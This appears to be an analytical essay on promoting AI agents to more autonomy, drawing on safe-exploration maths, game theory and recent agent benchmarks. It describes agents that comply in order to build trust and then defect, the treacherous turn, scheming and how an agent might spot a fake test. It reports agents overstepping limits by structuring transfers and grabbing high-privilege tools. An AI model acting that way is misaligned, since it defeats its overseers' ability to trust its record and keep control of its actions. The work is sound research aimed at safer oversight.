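Suppose the email assistant also orders office supplies and may spend up to $100 on each order. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The user can tolerate returning 12% of orders. The assistant has placed 150 orders at close to $100, and the user has returned none of them. The formula for clean records in the previous section gives a 95% upper bound of 2% on the return rate, so the safety margin is 12% − 2%, or 0.10.

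Now assume that safety falls by at most 0.002 for each extra dollar. Since 0.10/0.002 = 50, the user can raise the limit by $50, to $150, where the margin will be zero at worst.

The assistant then places 150 orders at about $150, and four are returned. The upper bound on the return rate is now 6% and the margin is 0.06, so the next increase can be at most $30, to $180. The user could not have justified $180 at the outset, because an increase of $80 might have reduced safety by 0.16, and the margin was only 0.10. It is justified now because the measurement at $150 showed that safety had fallen by less than the assumption allowed.

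If the measured margin goes on falling at the same rate, by 0.04 for every $50, the increases shrink:

| Current limit | Measured margin | Largest next increase |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.10 | $50 |
| $150 | 0.06 | $30 |
| $180 | 0.036 | $18 |
| $198 | 0.0216 | $10.80 |

Each increase is 60% of the one before, so their total can never exceed 50/(1 − 0.6) = $125. The limit therefore approaches $225, where the margin reaches zero, but never passes it. The last steps also require the most data to justify, because a margin of 0.02 requires a much more precise estimate than a margin of 0.10, and halving the error of an estimate takes about four times as many orders.

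The orders in the example have to be close to the limit, because 150 error-free orders for $10 pens would not show how the assistant handles $100 purchases. "Safe" means a tolerable failure rate, and four orders did go wrong at $150. The method is therefore a poor fit for failures that must not happen even once.

The return rate also leaves out the cost of each mistake, which grows with the limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to handle several safety requirements at once. The extended algorithm tries a setting only if the setting meets all of them with high probability. The user could set one requirement for the return rate and another for the money lost per month, then raise the limit by the smaller of the two increases they allow.

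### Permissions with no halfway point

This method suits a spending limit, which can be raised in steps as small as needed, but not permission to delete messages permanently, which the assistant either has or doesn't have.

The formula can still be applied if the distance between archiving and deleting is set at 1, but the Lipschitz constant is then the largest amount by which deleting could be less safe than archiving, which is what the user wanted to find out. With money, the assumption covers many small steps, and the user can compare it with the results of the early ones, whereas going from archiving to deleting is a single step, for which the user has to rely entirely on the assumption.

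Sometimes the user can add an intermediate step. Before allowing permanent deletion, the user could let the assistant move messages to the trash, where they remain recoverable for a while, and count how many have to be restored. If the assistant would choose the same messages for permanent deletion, this count measures how often it chooses wrongly. The user still has to estimate the extra harm of losing a message for good, but can judge that better than the assistant's error rate.

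Allowing an agent one permanent deletion a day, then two, then five, limits the damage while the user learns. But the first deletion differs from archiving as much as the thousandth does, so limiting the number of deletions doesn't justify allowing the first one.

### Steps that cannot be undone

In SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues also assume that trying a setting does not change the state of the system, so the drone can go back to its old setting after a test flight. They contrast this with earlier work on exploration in which a system must be able to recover from any state it visits. They describe that problem as more general and much harder, and note that a safe plan does not always exist.

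Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, study a robot moving among obstacles whose positions it does not know. The robot must be able to reach each measurement location by a safe path, then return by a safe path to a region already known to be safe. They call the places that satisfy both conditions the *reachable returnable safe set*. The basic version of their method plans the whole round trip before the robot moves. A more efficient version, SAGEMPC, revises the plan as soon as the robot gets new information, with the same guarantee of safety.

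They use a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, with an obstacle somewhere along its path, to illustrate what can go wrong. The pendulum has to approach the obstacle to learn where it is, but by the time it is close enough to detect it, a collision is unavoidable. Every position along the way was safe in itself, but from some point on there was no safe way to continue. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such systems by assumption, which many robots, including cars and drones, satisfy.

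Revoking an AI agent's permission is usually easy, but undoing what the agent did with it may be impossible. A user can cut the spending limit back to $100 in seconds, and most shops accept returns. But if the assistant emailed a confidential document yesterday, revoking its permission to send mail won't bring the document back. Even a promotion with a comfortable safety margin can therefore be a bad candidate for trial and error.

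Late detection has the same effect on agents as on the pendulum. The longer the assistant works without a check, the more of its mistakes may become permanent before anyone sees them, so returnability depends on task length as well as on permissions. Another difficulty is that Prajapat and colleagues assume the robot's dynamics are known and only the hazards are unknown. An email user has no comparable model of how correspondents will react to a message, and so cannot plan the round trip. A mailbox backup is therefore valuable because it lets the user reverse a deletion without having to predict anything.

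### Constants that nobody knows

The proofs behind SafeOpt are sound, but they depend on constants that the user has to supply. The confidence range around each prediction is the model's standard deviation times a multiplier, β. The formula for β requires an upper bound on the *norm* of the unknown safety function, which roughly measures how irregular the function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that they know of no way to derive such a bound from realistic knowledge about a real problem. As far as they know, every earlier implementation just picked a value for β, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. The 2015 drone experiment set β to 2 and also dropped the Lipschitz constant.

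To measure how much this matters, they generated 100 functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function.

| Version | Exploration never started | Runs with an unsafe choice | Unsafe runs on the worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
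| Norm assumed to be 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO, their alternative | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing β by rule of thumb was usually harmless, but on one function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe choice. Being cautious eliminated the unsafe choices but often prevented any exploration. Even with the correct norm, which nobody would know outside an experiment like this one, the algorithm failed to start exploring in almost a third of runs.

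Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on two constants that are easier to interpret, the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement noise. It admits a new setting x′ if a measurement y at a familiar setting x satisfies y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. The statistical model still helps decide what to try next, but a bad model can no longer make the algorithm unsafe. If both constants are right, safety is certain, not just probable. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could, although it explored well in their tests.

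This is an improvement, but the user still has to know L. Fiedler and colleagues had generated the functions in their experiments, so they could calculate L from them and add 10%. They point out that estimating L from data is unsuitable when safety is critical, because collecting the data means trying settings that must already be safe. Bottero and colleagues also call L difficult to choose. Their method doesn't use it, but they still have to assume a bound on the norm.

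In the spending example, L was 0.002 per dollar. The user might estimate it from orders below $100, but cannot tell from those orders what happens above $100. More expensive items might come from suppliers who do not accept returns, or require a contract that the assistant has never had to read. If the true rate were 0.004, as many as 22% of orders at $150 might go wrong, nearly twice what the user can tolerate, and the user would discover this only after raising the limit. Assuming 0.01 to be safe would reduce the first increase from $50 to $10.

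LoSBO's noise bound, E, is hard to apply to agents. A single order is either returned or not, so one observation can differ from the underlying rate by almost 1. With E that large, the rule would never admit any new actions. The user would have to average over many orders, and the guarantee would again hold only with high probability.

Defining the distance between actions is harder still. Money has an obvious measure, but it is unclear how far replying to a customer is from offering that customer a refund. L has no meaning until somebody decides how to measure such distances, and the guarantee is only as good as that decision.

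### Classifiers retrained at every step

Research on *gradual domain adaptation* seems at first to give more reason for optimism about small steps. It concerns classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) whose inputs change over time. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to label photographs of high school students by gender, using pictures from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other pictures from those years, but only 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973.

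They then tried to adapt the classifier without giving it additional correct labels. In *self-training*, the classifier labels new pictures, and the researchers train a new classifier on those labels. Doing this directly with the latest pictures raised accuracy only to 77%, while doing it in stages, through the pictures from the intervening years, raised it to 84%. After a small change, most of the classifier's own labels are still correct, so the next classifier learns mostly from correct examples.

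However, some labels are wrong, and the next classifier learns from those too. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound in which each step can multiply the loss (a measure of error) by a factor of at least 2. If the initial loss is 1% and the factor is 2, then even with unlimited data the bound after T steps is 2^(T+1) × 1%. That is 64% after five steps and more than 100% after six, which makes the bound uninformative. They also construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially, so no better bound is possible for this method under the same assumptions.

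Later work gives a less gloomy picture under different assumptions. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound of the form

final error ≤ initial error + a × TΔ + b × T/√n + c/√(nT),

where T is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between one stage and the next, and n is the number of examples per stage. (The letters a, b and c stand for constants and slowly growing factors.) The number of steps now adds to the error instead of multiplying it.

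The formula also shows why an intermediate number of steps is best. TΔ is the total length of the path from the first stage to the last. Dividing a direct path into more steps doesn't change its length, since twice as many steps are each half as long. But every step adds some error from its limited sample, which is the third term, while the fourth term shrinks as more stages supply more data. Experiments by Wang and colleagues on four data sets support the existence of an optimum between the extremes. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds that the stages should be evenly spaced along the shortest path between start and finish, and describes a way to generate artificial intermediate examples where real ones are scarce.

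It also matters what changes gradually. Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers on images of handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. When the rotation increased a little at each stage, staged self-training reached 87.9% accuracy, against 33.0% for adapting directly to the most rotated images. In another version, each stage mixed a few more of the most rotated images in with upright ones. The mixture changed just as gradually, but accuracy was only 33.5%, barely better than adapting directly. Allowing an email assistant more permanent deletions each week is like the second version, because the share of deletions rises slowly but there is no intermediate step between archiving and deleting for anyone to learn from.

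### What small steps do for an agent that stays the same

In all these experiments, researchers retrained the classifier at every stage, and the improvement came from the retraining. The original classifier would have scored about 75% on the pictures from 1969 to 1973 whether or not it had first worked through the years in between. A promoted agent is in the position of that original classifier. Its user changes its limits, and the model stays as it was, so small steps do not make it any better at the new work. (An assistant that uses its own past replies as examples is a partial exception, and it could pass on its mistakes in the same way as self-training does.)

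The only part of the theory that applies is a lemma by Wang and colleagues about a classifier that nobody retrains. It again assumes smoothness, this time of the classifier's outputs and the measure of error. Under that assumption, the classifier's error in two settings differs by at most a constant times the distance between the settings. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a user who takes ten small steps without looking at the results in between has the same guarantee at the end as a user who takes one large step.

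Small steps help an unchanged agent only because the user can measure its performance after each one and stop if necessary. Self-training has no correct labels at the intermediate stages, so errors can build up unnoticed. By contrast, a user who checks the agent's orders at $150 has a measurement of safety at that level instead of a worst-case guess, and can base the next step on that measurement.

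Measurement takes data, so a version of the trade-off between more steps and smaller steps applies here too. Suppose the user in the spending example can check only 150 orders in total, and none of them is sent back. The user divides the orders equally among stages and raises the limit after each stage by as much as the rule allows.

| Stages | Orders per stage | Upper bound on return rate | Increase per stage | Total increase |
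|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 2.0% | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | 75 | 3.9% | $40 | $81 |
| 3 | 50 | 5.8% | $31 | $93 |
| 5 | 30 | 9.5% | $12 | $62 |
| 10 | 15 | 18.1% | none | none |

Three stages raise the limit the most. With ten, each stage has so few orders that the upper bound exceeds the 12% the user can tolerate, so the limit cannot rise. Each additional stage also adds another 5% chance that its bound is wrong. If the user wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together, two stages are best and raise the limit by about $72 in total.

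## Game theory: agents whose good conduct depends on what they can gain

Checking an agent after each small increase in autonomy helps only if its conduct at one level is a fair guide to its conduct at the next. The smoothness assumption guarantees this, and it is often reasonable for honest mistakes, since slightly harder work usually produces slightly more of them. It may not hold for misconduct, because an agent that breaks rules only when it benefits could go from perfect compliance to certain violation as soon as the gain is large enough.

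Economists have studied such agents for decades, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models mostly describe borrowers, advisers and employees, and AI agents may or may not resemble them.

### A threshold model

Suppose that whenever an agent could break a rule, it compares the gain from the violation, g, with the value it places on continued trust, V. It loses V if the user catches the violation. The gain can be anything that serves the agent's aims, such as a higher task score for a software agent. If the user catches every violation, the agent complies as long as g is below V.

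Let V be 100, and let the email assistant have three possible levels of permission. (These numbers are invented.)

| Level | New permission | Gain from a violation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies | 10 | Complies |
| 2 | Send replies | 50 | Complies |
| 3 | Pay invoices | 150 | Violates |

The user does not know whether the assistant is of this kind or is trustworthy, meaning that it complies whatever the gain. Both kinds complete every task at the first two levels without a violation, so a clean record has probability 1 either way. If the user's initial confidence that the assistant is trustworthy is p, Bayes' rule gives

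confidence after n clean tasks = (p × 1) / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p.

A user who starts out 70% confident is still 70% confident after ten tasks or ten million. The same record would be good evidence against carelessness, because an agent that failed on a random 1% of tasks would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 600 without a failure.

If V is unknown, the user can learn from a clean record, because a clean record at a gain of 50 rules out agents whose threshold is below 50. Suppose the assistant has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, and otherwise has a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 200. A clean record at 50 raises the chance that it is trustworthy to 57%. More tasks at 50 would not change this estimate, because only the largest gain the assistant has passed up matters. A user who wants to learn from a record therefore needs to know what the assistant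 would have gained from a violation in each task.

If the user now goes straight to tasks with a gain of 150, the chance of a violation is about 29%. Raising the gain by 10 at a time leaves the total chance of a violation by 150 unchanged, but an assistant with a threshold of 63 would reveal itself by committing a violation at 70 instead of at 150. Small steps therefore limit the damage from an agent with a fixed threshold, even though they cannot reveal the threshold in advance.

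Promotion can also move the threshold. If the user checks less often and catches only 40% of violations, the agent loses an average of 0.4 × 100 = 40 per violation, and the same assistant will now violate at level 2. Longer tasks can have this effect without any new permission. However, an agent that expects a promotion has more to lose, so V rises. That keeps it honest for now, but its good conduct at level 2 may be due to what it expects to gain at level 3.

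### Building trust and cashing in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a situation in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by the other's actions. The other party benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or useful service, and in some circumstances it later benefits from exploiting that reputation.

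*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) summarises the two models in Sobel's paper. In one, chance determines how much is at stake in each period, so an enemy can build trust by being truthful on small matters and then exploit that trust when the stakes are large. In the other, one player sets the size of a loan, and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans grow gradually. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in this literature as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on. In their own model, a spy leaves secret information unused for a while so that the target thinks the spy knows nothing and acts more openly.

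A worked example in *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) shows how little a board can learn from good conduct. Each period, the board fills a post with one of two candidates. The first is a safe choice, worth 0.5 to the board. The second is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they follow the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the second candidate is loyal, meaning they share its preference. For a single period, it would choose the safe candidate, because the second candidate's expected value is only 1/3.

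Over five periods, the board appoints the second candidate for at least the first four. A disloyal candidate in the post gets 3 from their own policy and 2 from the board's, so a violation gains them 1. Once exposed, they lose the post and get only 1 per period. These payoffs determine what continued trust is worth to them:

| Period | Gain from a violation | Value of continued trust | Disloyal candidate's policy |
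|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | The board's |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | The board's |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | The board's |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either, with equal probability |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Their own |

In period 3, for example, a disloyal candidate who keeps the board's trust can expect 4 over the last two periods, compared with 2 if exposed. After three periods of good service, the board's confidence that the candidate is loyal is still one in three, because loyal and disloyal candidates have acted the same way. A fourth good period raises it only to one in two.

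The stakes never change in this example. The disloyal candidate defects because the remaining future shrinks, which lowers V until it no longer exceeds the gain. A user might have the same effect on such an agent, without changing its permissions, by telling it that another product will replace it next month.

The board's choice is reasonable, because good service is worth the same to it whatever the motive, and it can expect about 4.2 over the five periods, against 2.5 from the safe candidate. But a disloyal period leaves it only 0.5 worse off than the safe candidate would. The choice would look much worse if one betrayal could cancel the gains from years of good service.

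### Starting small

The economist Joel Watson reaches a more encouraging result in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In both papers, two partners jointly set the stakes of their relationship, which start low and grow, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best arrangements that the second paper identifies, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly, and trustworthy ones can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. Small stakes lead an untrustworthy partner to betray early, when betrayal does little harm, whereas in Sobel's account they conceal such a partner.

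A later model by Hua and Watson lets us work out when each result applies. In each period, a principal sets the stakes α between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both receive α and the relationship continues. If the agent betrays, it receives α × x, the principal loses α × c, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows x. Both players value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, so a low δ means they are impatient.

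Cooperating forever at full stakes is worth 1/(1 − δ). An agent with a higher x than that is bad, in the sense that it is certain to betray at some point. It can betray now and receive αx, or cooperate for one more period and betray at the next stakes, α′, which is worth α + δα′x. These are equal when

α′/α = (1 − 1/x)/δ.

If the stakes grow faster than this, the agent does better by waiting. Hua and Watson give an example in which δ is about 0.905 and x ranges from 11.5 to 30 among bad agents. The formula then gives critical growth rates between 0.9% and 6.8% per period. If growth is below 0.9%, every bad agent betrays at once, and if it is above 6.8%, every bad agent waits until the stakes stop growing. Hua and Watson construct both outcomes from these figures, and in the second, no bad agent betrays before period 30, when the stakes reach their maximum.

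The difference in speed is considerable. Raising the stakes tenfold takes about 250 periods at 0.9% and about 35 at 6.8%. The acceptable speed also depends on how patient the agent is, as the formula shows for an agent with x = 30:

| Value of a payoff next period (δ) | Fastest growth at which the agent still betrays at once |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.97 | None, because the agent is no longer bad |

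Impatient agents reveal themselves even when the stakes rise quickly, and patient ones only when the stakes rise slowly. A sufficiently patient agent never betrays, because the cooperation it would give up is worth more to it than the betrayal. This would not hold for an agent that gained little from cooperating or an enormous amount from betraying.

A user could make an agent effectively less patient by replacing agents at random. With a 5% chance of replacement each period, δ falls from 0.905 to 0.86, and the critical rate for x = 30 rises from 6.8% to 12.5%. But the value of cooperating forever also falls, from 10.5 to 7.1, which gives an agent with x = 8 a reason to betray when it would otherwise have stayed honest.

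Whether the principal prefers early betrayal depends on how its loss from a betrayal compares with the agent's gain. Hua and Watson find that if the principal loses more than any agent could gain, its best outcome is for all bad agents to betray in the first period. If it loses less than even the least tempted bad agent would gain, it prefers them to wait, because it benefits from their cooperation in the meantime. Harm that a user cannot undo, such as a leaked document, probably belongs to the first case.

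### Keeping to the schedule

Slow escalation works only if the agent expects it to stay slow. Suppose all bad agents would betray in the first period under the announced plan. An agent that cooperates in that period must then be good, so the principal would want to skip the rest of the plan and go straight to full stakes. But a bad agent that foresees this will cooperate in the first period and betray in the second. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the principal would never want to revise in this way. Under these plans, the stakes still start small and rise gradually, and the bad agents with the most to gain betray first. Watson likewise contrasts the quick separation in the 2002 paper with the outcome in the 1999 paper, where the plan had to survive renegotiation.

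This is a problem for anyone who promotes an agent early because its trial is going well. If a user plans a six-month trial but ends it after six good weeks, an agent that can anticipate this needs to behave well for only six weeks to be promoted.

The principal also needs to be able to start with small stakes. In Hua and Watson's model, if the only options are no trust and full trust, and too few agents are good, the principal never extends any trust. Permission to delete messages permanently is close to an all-or-nothing choice. Hua and Watson cite laboratory experiments in which players who knew little about each other's motives built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

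However, gradually rising stakes do not prove that an agent is being screened. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies an informed party advising a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias. When the potential bias is large, the best arrangement for both again starts small, but a biased decision-maker keeps imitating an unbiased one with some probability for much of the relationship. Neither side wants the bias exposed early, because that would end communication that benefits both. With a larger conflict of interest, the stakes start smaller but grow faster, which is the opposite of what a user should do to make a patient agent reveal itself.

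### The treacherous turn

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of the *treacherous turn*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes researchers who test an AI in a closed environment, get excellent results and release it. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

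The AI may have planned the turn from the start, like the enemy in Sobel's model. It need not care about its own survival. Bostrom suggests that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that its developers shut it down, believe they have learned something and place more trust in a successor with similar goals. The successor would then stand to gain from trust that the first AI earned, and replacing agents at random would do little to make the first AI impatient.

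Bostrom also describes a turn that requires no early deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money, because these are its only ways of pleasing the sponsor. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please the sponsor more. In his example the AI becomes more intelligent, but a promotion could have a similar effect on an agent that stays the same. An assistant whose goal is an empty inbox will file messages carefully while it can only file them, and may delete them once it has permission to. It was not filing carefully to protect anyone's trust, so V does not affect its behavior. Such an agent has no reason to behave differently in a test, so a trial on a copy of the mailbox would probably expose it.

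### From safe situations to dangerous ones

An agent that is protecting its reputation might behave well in the copied mailbox and badly in the real one. Carlsmith worries about a broader version of this problem, the leap from safe tests to dangerous options, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". For an agent like the one in the threshold model, safe tests and dangerous options differ in the worst possible way, because the size of the opportunity both makes a test dangerous and determines what the agent does.

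He divides the task into four steps. Developers have to get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, make sure it is not faking compliance, rule out other reasons it might fail in dangerous situations, and give it instructions that forbid the dangerous conduct. He considers the second step the hardest because an AI that fakes well behaves just like one with safe motives.

Carlsmith is more hopeful once faking is ruled out. He imagines an AI that has learned in training not to press a button for extra computing power, even though pressing it would help with its tasks. The AI has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Before it does, its developers can test it on fans of several other teams that they also left out of training. If it leaves the button alone each time, it will probably do so with Dolphins fans too. A user can rehearse some promotions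 in this way, for instance by trying an assistant with a few new suppliers before giving it access to the whole list. Carlsmith cautions that the move to dangerous options may differ from every move that developers can safely rehearse.

He also thinks that giving new options to an AI whose capabilities stay fixed is easier to get right than improving its capabilities at the same time. He compares giving a person who seems extremely nice a chance to kill you and steal your money with giving them the same chance after an intelligence-enhancing drug. The promotions discussed here are the easier kind. Success with one dangerous set of options is also meaningful evidence that the developers' general approach works, although each further set is a new leap with its own risk.

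Developers could also present the AI with a fake opportunity that looks real. If the assistant in the threshold model believed that it could gain 150, its response would show how it behaves at that level, which thousands of tasks at 10 and 50 could not show. Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on this, because a capable AI may recognise the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Retraining an AI until it passes such tests is also risky, because the AI may learn to hide its aims better. He therefore distinguishes training against a test from using the test only to check the result, which he thinks is much less likely to teach the AI to hide its aims.

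### Do current agents have thresholds?

This reasoning assumes an agent that knows what it could gain or lose and cares about what happens after the current task. Current models may not have goals that are stable and far-reaching enough. Carlsmith treats awareness of one's situation and goals that extend beyond the present episode as separate ingredients of *scheming*, his term for deceiving developers as part of a plan to gain power. He notes that researchers currently do much of the science of AI without an AI working against them. If an agent doesn't care about later tasks, its V is close to zero, so it would misbehave even for a gain of 10, and its record at level 1 would show this. For such agents, a clean record under narrow limits is better evidence than the threshold model suggests. Longer tasks could weaken this objection, because an agent in the middle of a month-long project has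 later stages of the same project to protect.

Good conduct may also not depend on comparing gains. Most people who would not rob a friend have not calculated how much they would need to gain to do it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay by Carlsmith, argues that safety will rest largely on motives to reject certain actions as such, rather than on an AI wanting the same long-term outcomes as people. An agent with firm motives of this kind has no threshold of gain above which it would misbehave. Its record would look the same as that of an agent with a high threshold, so a user would need evidence other than its conduct to tell them apart.

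Such evidence may exist, because an agent's aims can show in more than its actions. The trustworthy assistant and the calculating one behave identically at level 2, but the calculating one has to conclude somewhere that a gain of 50 is not worth the risk. That reasoning might appear in the text many models write before they act, or in a model's internal processing. Carlsmith also mentions adding noise to a model's internals, which might disrupt its ability to hide something. This is the most promising reply, because it does not assume that a record contains only outcomes, but it is still far from a dependable test. Carlsmith points out that models' written reasoning is already often unfaithful to what drives their behaviour, and that detailed methods for reading their internals seem very far from ruling out a hidden aim.

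Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that researchers had observed more cases of models behaving in ways at least close to scheming. These cases make calculating agents harder to dismiss as mere theory, but they do not establish that a model's conduct depends on how much it can gain. To find a threshold, researchers would have to keep the model and the task the same, vary only the gain from a violation or the chance of being caught, and look for a sudden change in conduct. Giving the same model more tools is a less direct test, because new tools can change how hard the task is as well as create opportunities for misconduct.

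## Controlled experiments: the same model with more tools and privileges

A promotion changes an agent's tools or permissions but not its model, and researchers can reproduce that much in a simulation. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade *structuring*, which means splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

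Two language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received the same requests and the same rules under three conditions. In the text-only condition, they could only write answers. In the permissive condition, they had a transfer tool, and the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them go through. In the blocking condition, they had the same tool, but the bank stopped forbidden transfers. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds in each condition, for a total of 1,500 runs.

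The table's text-only columns give the share of answers that broke the policy. The other columns give the share of runs in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with tool | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Ambiguous (a transfer described as an internal adjustment) | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
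| Complex (requires arithmetic first) | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Appeal to authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes unsafe behaviour. Part of the difference between the models with and without tools is built into the experiment, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The abstract also describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but Mistral 7B broke the policy in up to 18% of its written answers. On emergency requests, it broke the policy at the same rate with and without the tool.

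The text-only answers are still the kind of record a user has before giving an assistant its first tool, but here they were poor predictors of behavior with the tool. Llama 3.1 never broke the policy in text, but with the tool it broke the rules in 57% of runs on average across the five kinds of request, compared with 35% for Mistral 7B. A user choosing between the two by their text answers would have picked the model that broke the rules more often with the tool, although with only two models this could easily be chance.

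The figures themselves probably do not apply to current agents. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023, and transferring money was the only task. The requests were stress tests, and Yu and colleagues expect violations to be rarer in routine use.

### Attempts that the software blocks

Yu and colleagues distinguish *attempted* violations, in which the model calls the tool in a forbidden way, from *completed* ones, in which money moves. They report that Llama 3.1, when given complex requests, attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. They infer that guardrails can hide how often a model tries to break the rules.

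This gap may only reflect how the runs were pooled. Each condition had 50 complex requests, but the comparison is based on 100 runs, so it seems to combine the permissive and blocking conditions. The figures are what one would expect if the model behaved identically in both, trying a forbidden transfer 41 times in each. It would then have made 82 attempts in 100 runs, and only the 41 in the permissive condition could have succeeded.

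Their example of structuring is also hard to interpret. The request was to send $2,000 to another account as an "internal correction". In text, the model refused because of the limit. In the permissive condition it made two transfers of $1,000, and in the blocking condition it tried to send the full $2,000. But the researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, and they say that both versions of the bank gave the model the same information, so its first action should have been the same in both. The example shows that a model may split a payment without anyone suggesting it, but it cannot show that permissive software makes this more likely.

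Logging attempts is still a good idea. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, partly with prompts designed to break their safeguards, and detected no difference in how often the models attempted forbidden calls when software blocked those calls and when it didn't. If the same is true of ordinary requests, blocked attempts under the old limits are a fair estimate of what an agent would do once the block is gone. This works for a purchase above a spending limit, but not for deletions by an email assistant that has no deletion tool and so never attempts one.

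All six models also sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a loose connection between words and actions in seven small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Written refusals accompanied about a third of the harmful calls, yet training the models to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls in some of them without stopping legitimate tool use.

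### Using more privilege than the task needs

An agent given more autonomy usually keeps its old tools, so a new tool's effect on risk depends on when the agent uses it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 test scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges, and any of the six can complete the task alone. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager by using the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the company database, which bypasses the usual checks. Two AI judges and then human reviewers confirmed that the low-privilege tools were sufficient.

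Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all three low-privilege ones. Among eleven models, the rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, at 64.9%. It was below 10% for GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Much of this behaviour is a reaction to errors. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call would succeed. GPT-5.2 turned to a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

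*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models and, for three of them, added a version without errors. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a high-privilege tool in 6.1% of scenarios without errors and 63.4% with them, going from the lowest rate of the three to the highest. Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1% to 56.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9%. After an error, Llama often called a tool that did not exist, so its steady rate was not a strength.

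If a tool failed, an agent with only low-privilege tools could retry, try another or report the problem. Its record might include hundreds of harmless outages, and nobody could tell from them that the agent would have gone into the database if it had been able to. After promotion, it would respond to familiar situations in a new way.

The rerun also gives reasons not to take any single score too seriously:

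- Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9%, against 55.9% in the original study. The two studies differed in details such as the order of the tools and the software that ran the models.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 1.5%, but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, got three errors, and stopped to report them.
- Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0%, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The benchmark ignores a high-privilege call if the agent has already tried all three alternatives once, even though a second try would have worked.

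Parkinson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether labelling each tool with its privilege level would help. Labels cut the benchmark's measure by up to 19 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

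In a control condition, the tools carried labels with typical response times instead. This irrelevant information raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. Promotion normally changes the list of tools an agent reads before it acts, so it could affect how the agent handles even its old tasks.

### Can training make good conduct carry over?

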